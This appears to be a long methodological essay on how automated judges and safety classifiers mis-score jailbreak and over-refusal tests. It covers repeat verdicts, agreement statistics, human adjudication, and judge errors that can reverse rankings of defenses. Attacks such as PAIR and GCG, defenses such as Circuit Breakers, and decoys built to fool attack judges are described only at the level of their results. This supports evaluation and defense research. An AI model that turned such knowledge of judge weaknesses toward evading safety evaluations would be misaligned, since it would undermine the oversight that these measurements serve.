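Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks on five open models and had two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, judge each response up to ten times. They counted an attack as successful only if every verdict was "harmful". When they raised the number of verdicts from one to ten, the measured success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, it fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's temperature at zero, the rate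 did not fall, so the judge's randomness explains the whole drop.

The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper mentions a set of 10 prompts for some results, where a different result on one prompt moves the rate by 10 points, but its appendix gives the number as 1,000. The order of the attacks was the same with one verdict as with ten. This is somewhat reassuring about large differences, but a test with 10 prompts can't show whether two defenses one point apart would also stay in the same order.

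### The rule that every verdict must agree

The ten-verdict rule lowers the measured success rate whether or not the flags it removes are false. An output with flag probability p gets ten flags in a row with probability p¹⁰, which is about 0.1% when p is 50% and 35% when p is 90%. The rule therefore discards a truly harmful answer about two times in three even if the judge flags it on nine calls out of ten. Monteuuis and colleagues treat the rule as a correction for false flags and conclude that a single call overstates the success rate, but the lower rate alone doesn't establish that.

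Requiring ten flags in a row can also distort a comparison. Suppose the judge flags A's harmful answers on every call, but flags B's, which contain more warnings, on 90% of calls. The rule leaves A's count unchanged and removes about two thirds of B's.

Averaging the repeated verdicts avoids both problems. An output that the judge flags on half of its calls counts as half an event, so the total varies less than with a single call but has the same expected value. Evaluators still need human labels to check whether the total is right.

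### What temperature zero does

Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts more repeatable, though not perfectly so. In Yagubyan's test, the share of verdicts that went against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Commercial services can also return different text at temperature zero. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Anthropic models ten times each. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. (One-word verdicts should vary less than whole answers.)

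Setting a judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts more repeatable, but not necessarily more correct. A judge that answers with one word then always gives the more probable label, so it always flags an output with a 51% flag probability and never flags one with 49%. If a judge would flag each of 20 borderline outputs on 40% of calls at its normal temperature, it flags about eight of them at that temperature and none at temperature zero, and either number could be closer to the correct count.

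*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero on comparisons of answer quality. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most repeatable, each scoring about 0.99 out of 1 for agreement with itself, but both strongly favored answers in one position. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in its preferred position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. A judge that labels one output at a time can't have this particular bias, but it can repeat other mistakes just as consistently.

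*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found the same gap between consistency and correctness in models that score conversations. Repeated calls to the same model agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement), while models agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.56 to 0.75. Verdicts were more accurate at temperature 1 than at temperature 0.

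### Rewording the instructions and the outputs

To test the effect of wording, evaluators write two or three versions of the judge's instructions that state the same rule, then call the judge repeatedly on the same output with each version. They should compare how often the judge flags the output under each version instead of comparing single verdicts. If the judge flags it on five of ten calls under both versions, the wording made no visible difference. If the judge flags it on one of ten calls under one version and nine of ten under the other, the verdict depends on the wording.

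Yagubyan tried a second set of instructions on ten of the pairs, with 20 calls per version. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (ten pairs, each given to two judges). Some of those majorities were probably close to even, so chance could have changed them. The new version also told the judge to work step by step, so the two versions differed in more than phrasing.

A judge can also react to an output's wording, which matters when comparing defenses because extra training or a system prompt can change how a model phrases its answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested judges that choose the safer of two answers. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, adding an apology to the start of an answer could shift these judges' preferences by up to 98%. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras and colleagues, 2025) found that changes in style, or text placed before an answer, can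 make classifiers trained to detect harm miss cases they would otherwise flag.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, measured how an answer's style affects the verdicts of six judges. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 answers to requests for things such as financial advice or a hiring decision. It rewrote each answer in ten ways, for example more formally, more briefly or with the conclusion first. When the judges decided whether the versions of an answer were safe, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts matched 78% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5's 85%, and those of the other four judges over 97%.

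Not all of these changes are errors, because some rewrites made the advice more cautious or more forceful, which can change how safe it is. The judges also ran at their default temperatures, so the figures include some chance variation. High consistency wasn't always a good sign. When the answers were translated into five languages, GPT-4o-mini gave every answer in every language the same safety label. A judge that does this is perfectly consistent but can't distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones.

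### Swapping the judge, and why raw agreement misleads

The simplest way to compare two judges is to report the share of outputs on which they agree. When events are rare, this share is high even if the judges flag mostly different outputs. For example, if two judges each flag 10 of 500 outputs and have five flags in common, they agree on 98% of all outputs but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them flagged.

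| | Second judge flags | Second judge does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First judge does not | 5 | 485 | 490 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The two judges agree on 490 of the 500 outputs, or 98%. But each judge flags 10 outputs and they share only 5 of those flags, so they agree on only a third of the 15 outputs that at least one of them flags. A judge that never flagged anything would also agree with the first judge on 98% of outputs.

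Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach if they handed out their flags at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges that each flag 2% of outputs at random would both flag an output 0.04% of the time and both pass it 96.04% of the time, so chance agreement is 96.08%. With observed agreement of 98%, kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, compared with zero for the judge that never flags.

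The two judges in Yagubyan's study preferred the same answer on 22 of 29 pairs (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. Judges agree by chance much less often when both labels are common than when one is rare, so 76% agreement in this study is about as good as 98% agreement on rare events.

When events are very rare, a single output can determine kappa. If two judges each flag one of 500 outputs, kappa is 1 when they flag the same output and roughly zero when they flag different ones. Evaluators should therefore report the four counts in the table along with kappa. Readers can then see that "half the flags in common" means five of ten, which is compatible with a true share from 19% to 81%.

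Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judges assess the same answers. For agreement they used the average overlap and Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two judges. These are the results for answers in English:

| Question to the judges | Type of request | Overlap | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | Advice and decisions | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Did the model refuse? | Violence and other overt harm | 95.5% | 0.90 |
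| Is the answer safe? | Advice and decisions | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Is the answer safe? | Violence and other overt harm | 92.0% | 0.60 |

For refusals, the judges' overlap was higher on advice, but their alpha was higher on overt harm. The model hardly ever refused to give advice, so the judges could agree on nearly every answer without recognising the same refusals. The alpha of 0.40 is also fragile, because one or two of the 300 answers can account for such a small disagreement.

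The negative alpha for the safety of advice has a different cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly accepted them. The judges applied different rules, and averaging their verdicts would not settle which rule is right. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate. Its set of overt harms also has only 56 answers in English.

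In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) compared the built-in judge of Garak with an LLM judge, xAI's Grok 4.1. Garak is an open-source scanner that sends attacks to a model and counts the successes, mostly by looking for keywords or other text patterns. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models and had both judges score the same outputs, about 23,000 in all. The judges disagreed on more than 5% of outputs in 22 categories and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

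Most of these comparisons are between a simple text rule and a language model, so they overstate the effect of replacing one language-model judge with another. But even the lowest figure, 1.3%, is nearly as large as the 1.6-point gap in the 500-prompt comparison. Disagreements don't always change the measured rate, because the flags a new judge adds can offset the ones it drops. In the two-judge example above, the measured rate is 2% with either judge. Replacing the judge can also reverse the ranking of two defenses, depending on how the changed verdicts are split between them.

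### Comparing the judge with people

Judges can be consistent and agree with each other but still be wrong, so evaluators also need human labels. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four open judges with the majority label from three people on each of 596 HarmBench outputs. One judge was the classifier that the HarmBench team had trained for this task, and the others were small general-purpose models given short instructions. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are correct. The numbers of flags are derived from the published precision and sensitivity.

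| Judge | Flags | Precision | Sensitivity | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | about 315 | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | about 216 | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 50 | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 18 | 89% | 6% | 3% |
| People | about 270 | | | 45% |

The judges' measured harm rates on the same outputs range from 3% to 53%. The judge with the highest precision misses 83% of the harmful outputs, so precision alone would not reveal the problem. Gao did not tune the instructions, and larger models might do much better.

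*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also found that results depend heavily on which model the judge uses. It tested one simple judge design with several models on a set where 21% of outputs were events. F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.07 to 0.58. The paper adds that when events are rare, a judge that rarely flags anything can look good if it is scored by average error.

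The HarmBench classifier was about 90% accurate in Gao's comparison, but those outputs came from a set built to validate it. It did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the March 2026 audit whose judges were only slightly better than chance. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B and two sizes of Gemma 3). They sent the requests without an attack and with four attacks: PAIR, Best-of-N, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback to improve the attack.

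A judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark screened the outputs, and people labeled only those it flagged. The researchers labeled 2,370 outputs, and outside labelers who had passed a short quiz labeled the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labels, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, so the judge's precision on this collection was 22%. (The paper prints the harmful and non-harmful percentages swapped, giving 78% for the harmful outputs.)

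The researchers then drew 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tested four other judges on these outputs: Aegis Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests to 58% on those of the larger Gemma model. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

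Making the judges stricter or more lenient would not have solved the problem. When JailJudge scored outputs by Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a random harmful output scored higher than a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

Because of the screening, all of these accuracies describe hard cases. The screening also left out every harmful output that the StrongREJECT judge missed, so the audit can't estimate that judge's sensitivity.

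The researchers corrected each measured success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. If a judge reports a success rate of 60% and only 30% of its flags are correct, the corrected rate is 18%. This correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. It removes false flags but does not add the events that the judge missed. Gao recommends the same correction for the HarmBench classifier, but notes that it doesn't help a judge with low sensitivity. The correction would lower Qwen2.5-3B's measured rate from 3.0% to 2.7%, although the true rate is 45%.

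The audit also tested whether agreement between judges is a sign of correctness. It scored each output from 0, when the four judges split evenly, to 1, when they were unanimous. It then averaged the scores for each of the 100 requests and compared the averages with the judges' accuracy, but found no clear relationship. Having humans read only the outputs on which the judges disagreed would have missed the requests on which the judges were almost unanimously wrong.

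### Partial refusals

A partial refusal is an answer that declines part of a request but helps with the rest, or gives incomplete help surrounded by warnings. Suppose a user asks for a phishing email, and the model declines to write one but lists what makes such emails convincing. Whether that answer counts as harmful depends on how much help the rule requires for an answer to be labeled harmful.

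On the five-point scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the cut-off for harm lies between two similar levels. Level 2, "indirect refusal", includes answers that seem to engage with the request but give incomplete information. Level 3, "partial compliance", includes answers that give relevant information with significant caveats or incomplete instructions. The answer about phishing could fit either level. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well models withstand attacks, is stricter. It counts an answer as an event only if the answer gives usable help with the attacker's goal and, for technical requests, is specific enough for an expert to assess. One study could therefore count a partial refusal as an event when the other would not.

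Cases like these can make up much of the disagreement between judges and people. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), researchers testing a judge called Jev read 53 outputs from HarmBench's validation set one by one. They attributed 20 to errors by the judge, which a better judge could fix. They placed the other 33 on the boundary of the definition of harm, where a clearer rule is needed.

More detailed labels help to distinguish a judge's different kinds of error. Human readers in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) sorted answers into refusals, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text. Their labels showed that the study's judge often mistook refusals for compliance but rarely made the opposite mistake. A single agreement figure would not have shown this difference.

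Partial refusals also affect the over-refusal rate. If a model answers half of a harmless question and declines the rest, one judge may call that a refusal and another an answer. Evaluators should treat partial refusals as disputed even when the judge gives the same verdict on every call, and count them separately for each defense. If one defense produces many more of them, the comparison may depend mainly on the rule for classifying them, which people have to decide.

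### Judge panels

People often compensate for unreliable judges by taking a majority vote among several. If three judges each err on 10% of outputs, the majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% when their errors are independent, but still on 10% when they all err on the same outputs.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that safety judges tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. For each judge, the researchers measured accuracy on the outputs that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. Instead, it fell from a little over 50% to between 17% and 30%.

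A majority vote of judges can also be less accurate than its most accurate member. Erez and colleagues combined Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4. The majority was right on 88.1% of outputs, while Grok 4.1 alone was right on 89.3%. The correct answers came from another language model, GPT-5.2, which matched a human reader on 93% of a sample of 200. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a panel of three judges agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 labeled outputs. An error rate near 11% is too high to settle a one-point difference between defenses unless nearly all the errors cancel out.

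Requiring every judge to agree raises precision but misses many true events. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) compared two judges, Granite and HarmBench, with human labels on outputs from a small open model. Granite's flags were correct 14% of the time and HarmBench's 79%, but when both flagged an output, they were correct 88% of the time. Of the harmful outputs that at least one judge flagged, Granite flagged 85% and HarmBench 30%. Both flagged only about 15%, so requiring two flags would have missed the rest.

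Some panels divide the work instead of voting. The judging system in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) first checks for a refusal, then decodes any disguised text, and then scores separately whether the answer presents the harmful act as legitimate and whether it helps someone carry it out. The developers chose the models for these steps using 859 human-labeled responses. Nine people labeled 40 of these to measure human agreement, and one person labeled the rest. The labeled responses came from only 15 underlying requests, so they are weak evidence of how the system handles other kinds of harm.

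When the difference between defenses is small, a panel is most useful for finding disputed cases. Evaluators can send human readers every output that at least one judge flags, which keeps the true events that a vote would discard. They should also send a random sample of outputs that no judge flagged, because the panel can't reveal harm that all its members miss.

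## What judge errors do to a small difference

Every judge and panel that researchers have checked against human labels makes mistakes. How much these distort a comparison depends on how rare harm is and whether the judge makes the same mistakes on both defenses.

### The observed rate

If the true harm rate is p, the share of outputs that the judge flags is, on average,

observed rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

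Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation for attack success rates. It works the same way for over-refusal, with refusals as the events.

In the planning case, the true harm rates are 1% for A and 0.5% for B. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, so its false-positive rate is 2%. For A, the observed rate is 0.90% from harmful outputs plus 1.98% from harmless ones, or 2.88%. For B, it is 0.45% plus 1.99%, or 2.44%.

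Only 31% of A's flags and 18% of B's are true events. Because of the false flags, B's observed harm rate is only 15% lower than A's, even though B produces half as much harm.

### What the errors cost in prompts

Judge errors shrink the observed gap from 0.5 points to 0.44, and the false flags add variance. Using the observed rates in the sample-size formula raises the required sample from about 4,670 prompts per defense to about 21,000. The smaller gap multiplies the requirement by 1.3, and the extra variance multiplies it by 3.5.

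| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate, A | Observed rate, B | Prompts per defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00% | 0.50% | 4,670 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.90% | 0.45% | 5,190 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1.00% | 0.55% | 5,970 |
| 70% | 99.9% | 0.80% | 0.45% | 7,970 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 1.40% | 0.95% | 9,070 |
| 100% | 98% | 2.98% | 2.49% | 17,400 |
| 90% | 98% | 2.88% | 2.44% | 21,000 |

When harms are rare, false flags make a small difference much harder to detect than missed events do. Detecting the same difference takes fewer than half as many prompts with a judge that misses 30% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones as with a judge that misses none but wrongly flags 2%. A judge with a stricter standard for flagging harm is therefore often the better choice, provided that it is equally strict with both defenses.

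Judge errors raise the required number of prompts sharply as harm becomes rarer, because a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity still flags 2% of the harmless outputs. If the true harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, detecting the difference takes about 47,000 prompts per defense with a perfect judge and about 1.6 million with this one.

False flags can also cancel the benefit of a paired design, in which both defenses receive the same prompts. If B fails only where A fails, the comparison needs about 1,600 prompts with a perfect judge. With a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity and errs independently on the two outputs, it needs about 17,900. More prompts are needed because the defenses truly differ on only 0.5% of them, but the judge's errors make them appear to differ on about 4.4%.

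Pairing keeps more of its value if the judge tends to err on both outputs to the same prompt. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) derives this result and measures the correlation between a judge's errors on two web agents' attempts at the same task, where a web agent is a model that carries out tasks in a browser. The median correlation was 0.22, enough to recover only part of the value that pairing loses to judge errors.

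### Equal errors shrink the difference

If the judge has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on both defenses, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed gap = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true gap

In the planning case the factor is 0.90 − 0.02, or 0.88. The factor is positive for any judge that flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones, so the safer defense has the lower observed rate on average. Statisticians call this effect non-differential misclassification and have studied it in medical data since the 1950s.

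A single test can still rank the two defenses in the wrong order by chance, and judge errors make this more likely. With 500 separate prompts per defense, a perfect judge would flag B more often than A about 13% of the time. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would do so about 30% of the time.

### Unequal errors can reverse it

Differential judge error means that the judge's error rates differ between the defenses. Suppose the false-positive rate is still 2.0% on A's outputs but 2.5% on B's, with 90% sensitivity on both. These are the expected counts for 10,000 outputs from each defense:

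| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Harmful but missed | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless but flagged | 198 | 249 |
| All flags | 288 | 294 |

The observed rates are 2.88% for A and 2.94% for B, so B looks slightly worse even though it is safer. A larger test can make this wrong ranking more convincing. If the judge's false-positive rate on B were 3.0%, B's observed rate would be 3.44%, and a test with 21,000 prompts per defense would find A significantly safer about 90% of the time.

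Li gives the exact condition for a reversal. Applied to two defenses, the observed gap is

B's observed rate − A's observed rate = J × (B's true rate − A's true rate) + δ

where J is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate on A's outputs, and δ is the contribution of the differential error:

δ = (change in sensitivity from A to B) × B's true rate + (change in false-positive rate from A to B) × (1 − B's true rate)

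The order reverses when δ has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger than J times that gap. Here J times the gap is 0.44 points and δ is just under 0.50.

When harm is rare, a difference in false-positive rates changes the measured δ by nearly its full size, because almost all outputs are harmless. A difference in sensitivity changes it much less because it affects only the few harmful outputs. In the planning case, a false-positive rate of 2.44% on B's outputs is enough to make the two defenses look equal. For sensitivity alone to have the same effect, it would have to fall from 90% to 46% on A's outputs.

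Judge errors can distort over-refusal rates just as easily. The two refusal rates in the LessWrong commentary on Claude Opus 4.5 differ by 0.18 percentage points. A judge could produce that whole gap by mistaking two more answers per thousand for refusals in one model than in the other.

In the 500-prompt comparison, the judge flagged three of B's outputs. Even if all three flags are false, the upper end of a 95% interval for the judge's false-positive rate on B is about 1.7%. If the rate on A is equally low, false flags alone are unlikely to explain A's 11 flags. But the rate on A could be higher, and a rate of 2% would account for ten of them.

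A judge's error rates can also differ between defenses even when it applies the same standard to every output. Suppose it detects 90% of harmful answers about weapons but only 30% of harmful propaganda, whichever defense produced them. If all of A's failures are propaganda and all of B's are about weapons, the judge detects harm in 0.30% of A's outputs and 0.45% of B's, although the true rates are 1% and 0.5%. This could easily happen, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied between categories of harm, and a defense may block some categories better than others.

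### How a defense can change the judge's errors

In the planning case, the order reverses if the judge wrongly flags five more of every thousand harmless outputs from B. A defense can cause that by changing how the model writes, because judges react to tone and style, as the tests of apologies and rewritten answers showed. A defense can also change the length of the outputs, how the model refuses, and whether the text makes sense.

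Refusal style caused nearly all of the judge's errors in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defense for models that take spoken input. People labeled 500 outputs without knowing which model or defense had produced them, and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 43 harmless outputs and missed three harmful ones. In all 43 false flags, the model clearly refused and then added related but harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or advice on prevention. A defense that teaches a model to refuse this way will get more false flags than one that teaches it to refuse in a single sentence.

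The researchers conclude that their measured success rates are upper bounds and that they have, if anything, underestimated the defense's benefit. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the totals, because it requires the defended model to have received more of the false flags than the systems it is compared with. If the undefended model received most of them, the true benefit would be smaller than measured.

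Some defenses make outputs less coherent, and a measure that counts only refusals can then make a nearly unusable model look more helpful, because gibberish contains no refusal. Circuit Breakers, a well-known defense, trains a model to produce meaningless text when it meets an unsafe request. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared it with several other defenses, including the one the paper proposes. On Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers also garbled 77% of the responses to harmless prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, yet its measured over-refusal rate was 48.6 points lower than the undefended model's.

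AnchorRep, the defense that Wertheizer and colleagues propose, creates a different difficulty, which they call "hollow compliance". The defended model often gives a fluent answer that seems to comply with a harmful request but contains nothing usable. For example, it may give instructions that involve an invented device, the "Cerebro-Reader 3000". A judge that checks for a willing tone will flag such an answer, while one that checks for usable help will not.

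The researchers checked every apparent success against a defended model by hand and overturned the flag if the answer had no usable content. After this check, 1,900 attacks developed on other models succeeded between 0% and 1.1% of the time against the five defenses tested on Llama 3. That is zero to about 21 outputs per defense, so a few wrong verdicts on hollow or garbled text could have changed the defenses' ranking. A hand check must cover every system in the comparison. If evaluators remove false flags only from the defended models, the undefended model's success rate stays inflated and the defenses look more effective than they are.

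Garbled text can also lead a judge to flag harmless outputs as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a classifier that did this with outputs containing only a placeholder or an end-of-text marker, so the researchers who used it had to filter them out.

A judge's error rates may also vary with the length of the output. The developers of HarmBench found that measured attack success rates fell when models wrote longer outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues think it more likely that the judge's error rates changed than that the outputs became safer, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless.

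Some defenses mislead judges on purpose. Automated attacks often use a judge to decide whether they have succeeded, and a defended system can return harmless decoys that look like successes. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) tests this on 500 prompts. For each prompt, six judge configurations score a malicious response and a misdirecting one ten times. It calls the rate at which a judge accepts the decoys the "misdirection-induced false-positive" rate. An evaluator who used the same judge to measure harm would count the accepted decoys as harmful responses, so the defense would look worse the more often it fooled the judge.

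Direct evidence about defenses is still limited. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used models with no added defenses, though it warns that the meaningless text Circuit Breakers produces may make judges even less accurate.

### Two examples from older Claude models

Chouldechova and colleagues take two examples from a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who attacked several leading models. Anthropic has long since replaced the Claude models they tested, so the figures don't apply to current models or judges.

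Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified as harmful. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that "such false positives happen rarely on other models", so a comparison using either judge would have made Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was.

In the other example, the choice of judge reversed the order of two models:

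| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

The ChatGPT judge raised Haiku's measured success rate by 40 points and lowered Sonnet's by four. If each judge had the same error rates on both models, and was more likely to flag a harmful output than a harmless one, both would have ranked the safer model as safer, apart from chance. So unless chance caused the reversal, at least one judge had different error rates on the two models. The figures don't show which judge that was, or which model was safer.

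### Newer evidence from outside safety

Recent judges also err at different rates on different systems. Li had Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol judge whether code written by 35 AI coding agents fixed reported bugs, and compared their verdicts with test results. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed fixes and 69% of another's. All three judges accepted failed fixes more often when they came from more capable agents, even on the same tasks.

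Li also examined 20 pairs of successive versions of these agents. The most striking pair was a configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its high-effort successor. According to the tests, the share of bugs fixed changed by −0.4 points (95% interval −5.2 to +4.4). With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the share rose by 8.0 points, and with GPT-6 Sol it rose by 9.6. Both increases were statistically significant.

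The judged gap had the wrong sign in 11 of 60 comparisons (20 pairs, each scored by three judges), fewer than these errors might suggest. Li's simulations produced at least as many reversals with a judge that made equal errors on both versions, because many of the true gaps were small. Differential error mostly exaggerated improvements. In a separate test of customer-service agents, however, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the reference score ignored.

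These agents were fixing code and serving customers, so the sizes of the errors don't carry over to safety tests. Automated tests can also be wrong about whether a bug is fixed. But the study shows that a recent judge can judge successive versions of the same kind of system unequally. Evaluators also compare successive versions when they add a defense to a model.

### Why equal accuracy is no protection

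Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It doesn't distinguish false flags, which raise the observed rate, from missed events, which lower it. A judge can therefore be equally accurate on two defenses and still bias the comparison between them.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the observed rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second. With 1,000 outputs from each system, the judge makes 200 errors on each. On the first, it misses 120 successes and counts 80 failures as successes, for a total of 460 observed successes. On the second, it misses 50 and wrongly counts 150, for a total of 600.

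This problem is easier to overlook when events are rare, because even a very accurate judge can produce a misleading gap. Suppose defenses A and B each give 5 harmful outputs on 500 prompts, and the judge makes four errors on each defense, for an accuracy of 99.2%. If its errors on A are all false flags and its errors on B are all missed events, it flags nine outputs from A and one from B. The observed gap is 1.6 points, the same as in the 500-prompt comparison, even though the defenses are equally safe.

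A high overall score can hide the same imbalance. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and varied the prompts to see when the models would make unsupported claims. An automatic scorer labeled the answers, with an F1 score of 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one kind of prompt (1 of 38 answers) to 33.3% under another (7 of 21). With so few answers, the differences between the prompts were not statistically significant.

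A second check, on 300 matched pairs of models and questions, gave clearer evidence. By the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. With labels from a separate language model, which Crayton used as the reference, the gap fell to 2.3 points, and its 95% interval included zero. Changing seven of the 600 labels would have eliminated it. Two other comparisons kept their direction. Because no people labeled the answers, the study shows that two automatic judges disagreed, but it can't establish that the smaller gap is correct.

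### Error rates for each defense

To find out whether the judge is equally reliable on both defenses, evaluators need to measure its errors on each one separately. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this, as does Crayton. For each defense, the report should give the number of harmful outputs the judge flagged, harmful outputs it missed, harmless outputs it flagged and harmless outputs it passed. Readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity and their margins of error from these counts, but not from a single accuracy figure.

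The people labeling outputs should not know which defense produced them or what the judge decided. They should label outputs from the test itself, since a judge's accuracy on another model's outputs may not carry over. Evaluators also need to keep a sample chosen for difficulty separate from a representative one. In Crayton's study, 67% of flags under the neutral prompt were correct in a sample weighted toward difficult answers, compared with 96% in a balanced sample.

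Telling a false-positive rate of 2.0% from one of 2.5% with 80% power takes about 13,800 harmless outputs from each defense. When harm is rare, people don't have to read most of them. Almost every output is harmless, so reading all the flagged ones is enough to estimate the false-positive rate. In a planning-case test with 21,000 prompts per defense and equal judge errors, people would read about 600 flagged outputs from A and 510 from B. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the harmful outputs the judge missed are scattered among tens of thousands of unflagged ones, and people can usually read only a sample of those.

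The judge flagged only 14 outputs in the 500-prompt comparison, 11 from A and three from B, so people can read them all. If they reject eight of A's flags and none of B's, the judge's false-positive rate was about 1.6% on A and zero on B, and its false flags account for the entire gap.

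## How people settle the disputed cases

Human labels can overturn a comparison, so it matters how people produce them. Readers can interpret the rule in favor of the defense they hope will win, copy the judge's verdict, or never see the harmful outputs that the judge missed. Medical researchers have a similar problem, because deciding whether a trial patient has had a minor stroke takes judgment. The systematic review *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials* describes the usual solution. Investigators at each hospital assess the outcome first, then send scans, videos or notes to a central group of experts, who assess it again, normally without knowing which treatment the patient received. Researchers call this second assessment adjudication.

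Adapted to a test of AI defenses, the procedure has six steps:

1. Write the labelling rule before reading any outputs.
2. Collect every output that any judge flagged on any call.
3. Add a random sample of the outputs that no judge flagged, or read all of them.
4. Hide which defense produced each output and what the judge decided.
5. Have two people label each output separately, and bring in a third when they disagree.
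6. Treat every defense the same way at each step.

### The labelling rule

Evaluators who write the rule after seeing the outputs can favor one defense without meaning to. Suppose the three disputed flags on defense A in the 500-prompt comparison are all partial answers with warnings. A rule that excludes such answers lowers A's count from 11 to 8, and evaluators who have read the outputs know this when they choose the rule.

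A rule can be precise and still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting an output as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that anyone could apply but that measures nothing of interest. They also distinguish a study's success criterion from the judge used to approximate it, and suggest thinking of the criterion as an expert's decision on whether an answer violates a stated policy. The people who settle disputed cases need such a policy to apply.

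How an output is labeled can depend heavily on the rule, as two invented examples show. A user asks how to get into a music festival without a ticket. One model says it can't encourage this, warns that security staff may throw the user out, mentions that people who try it tend to look for a gate with few staff, and recommends buying a ticket. The other model agrees at once and gives numbered steps for printing the festival's logo and holding it under the ticket scanner, which won't work because the scanner reads a code.

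The five-point scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures compliance, whether or not the instructions would work. The answer with warnings best fits level 3, "partial compliance", and so counts as harmful. The useless answer belongs at level 5, the most harmful, because the model complied fully and without reservations.

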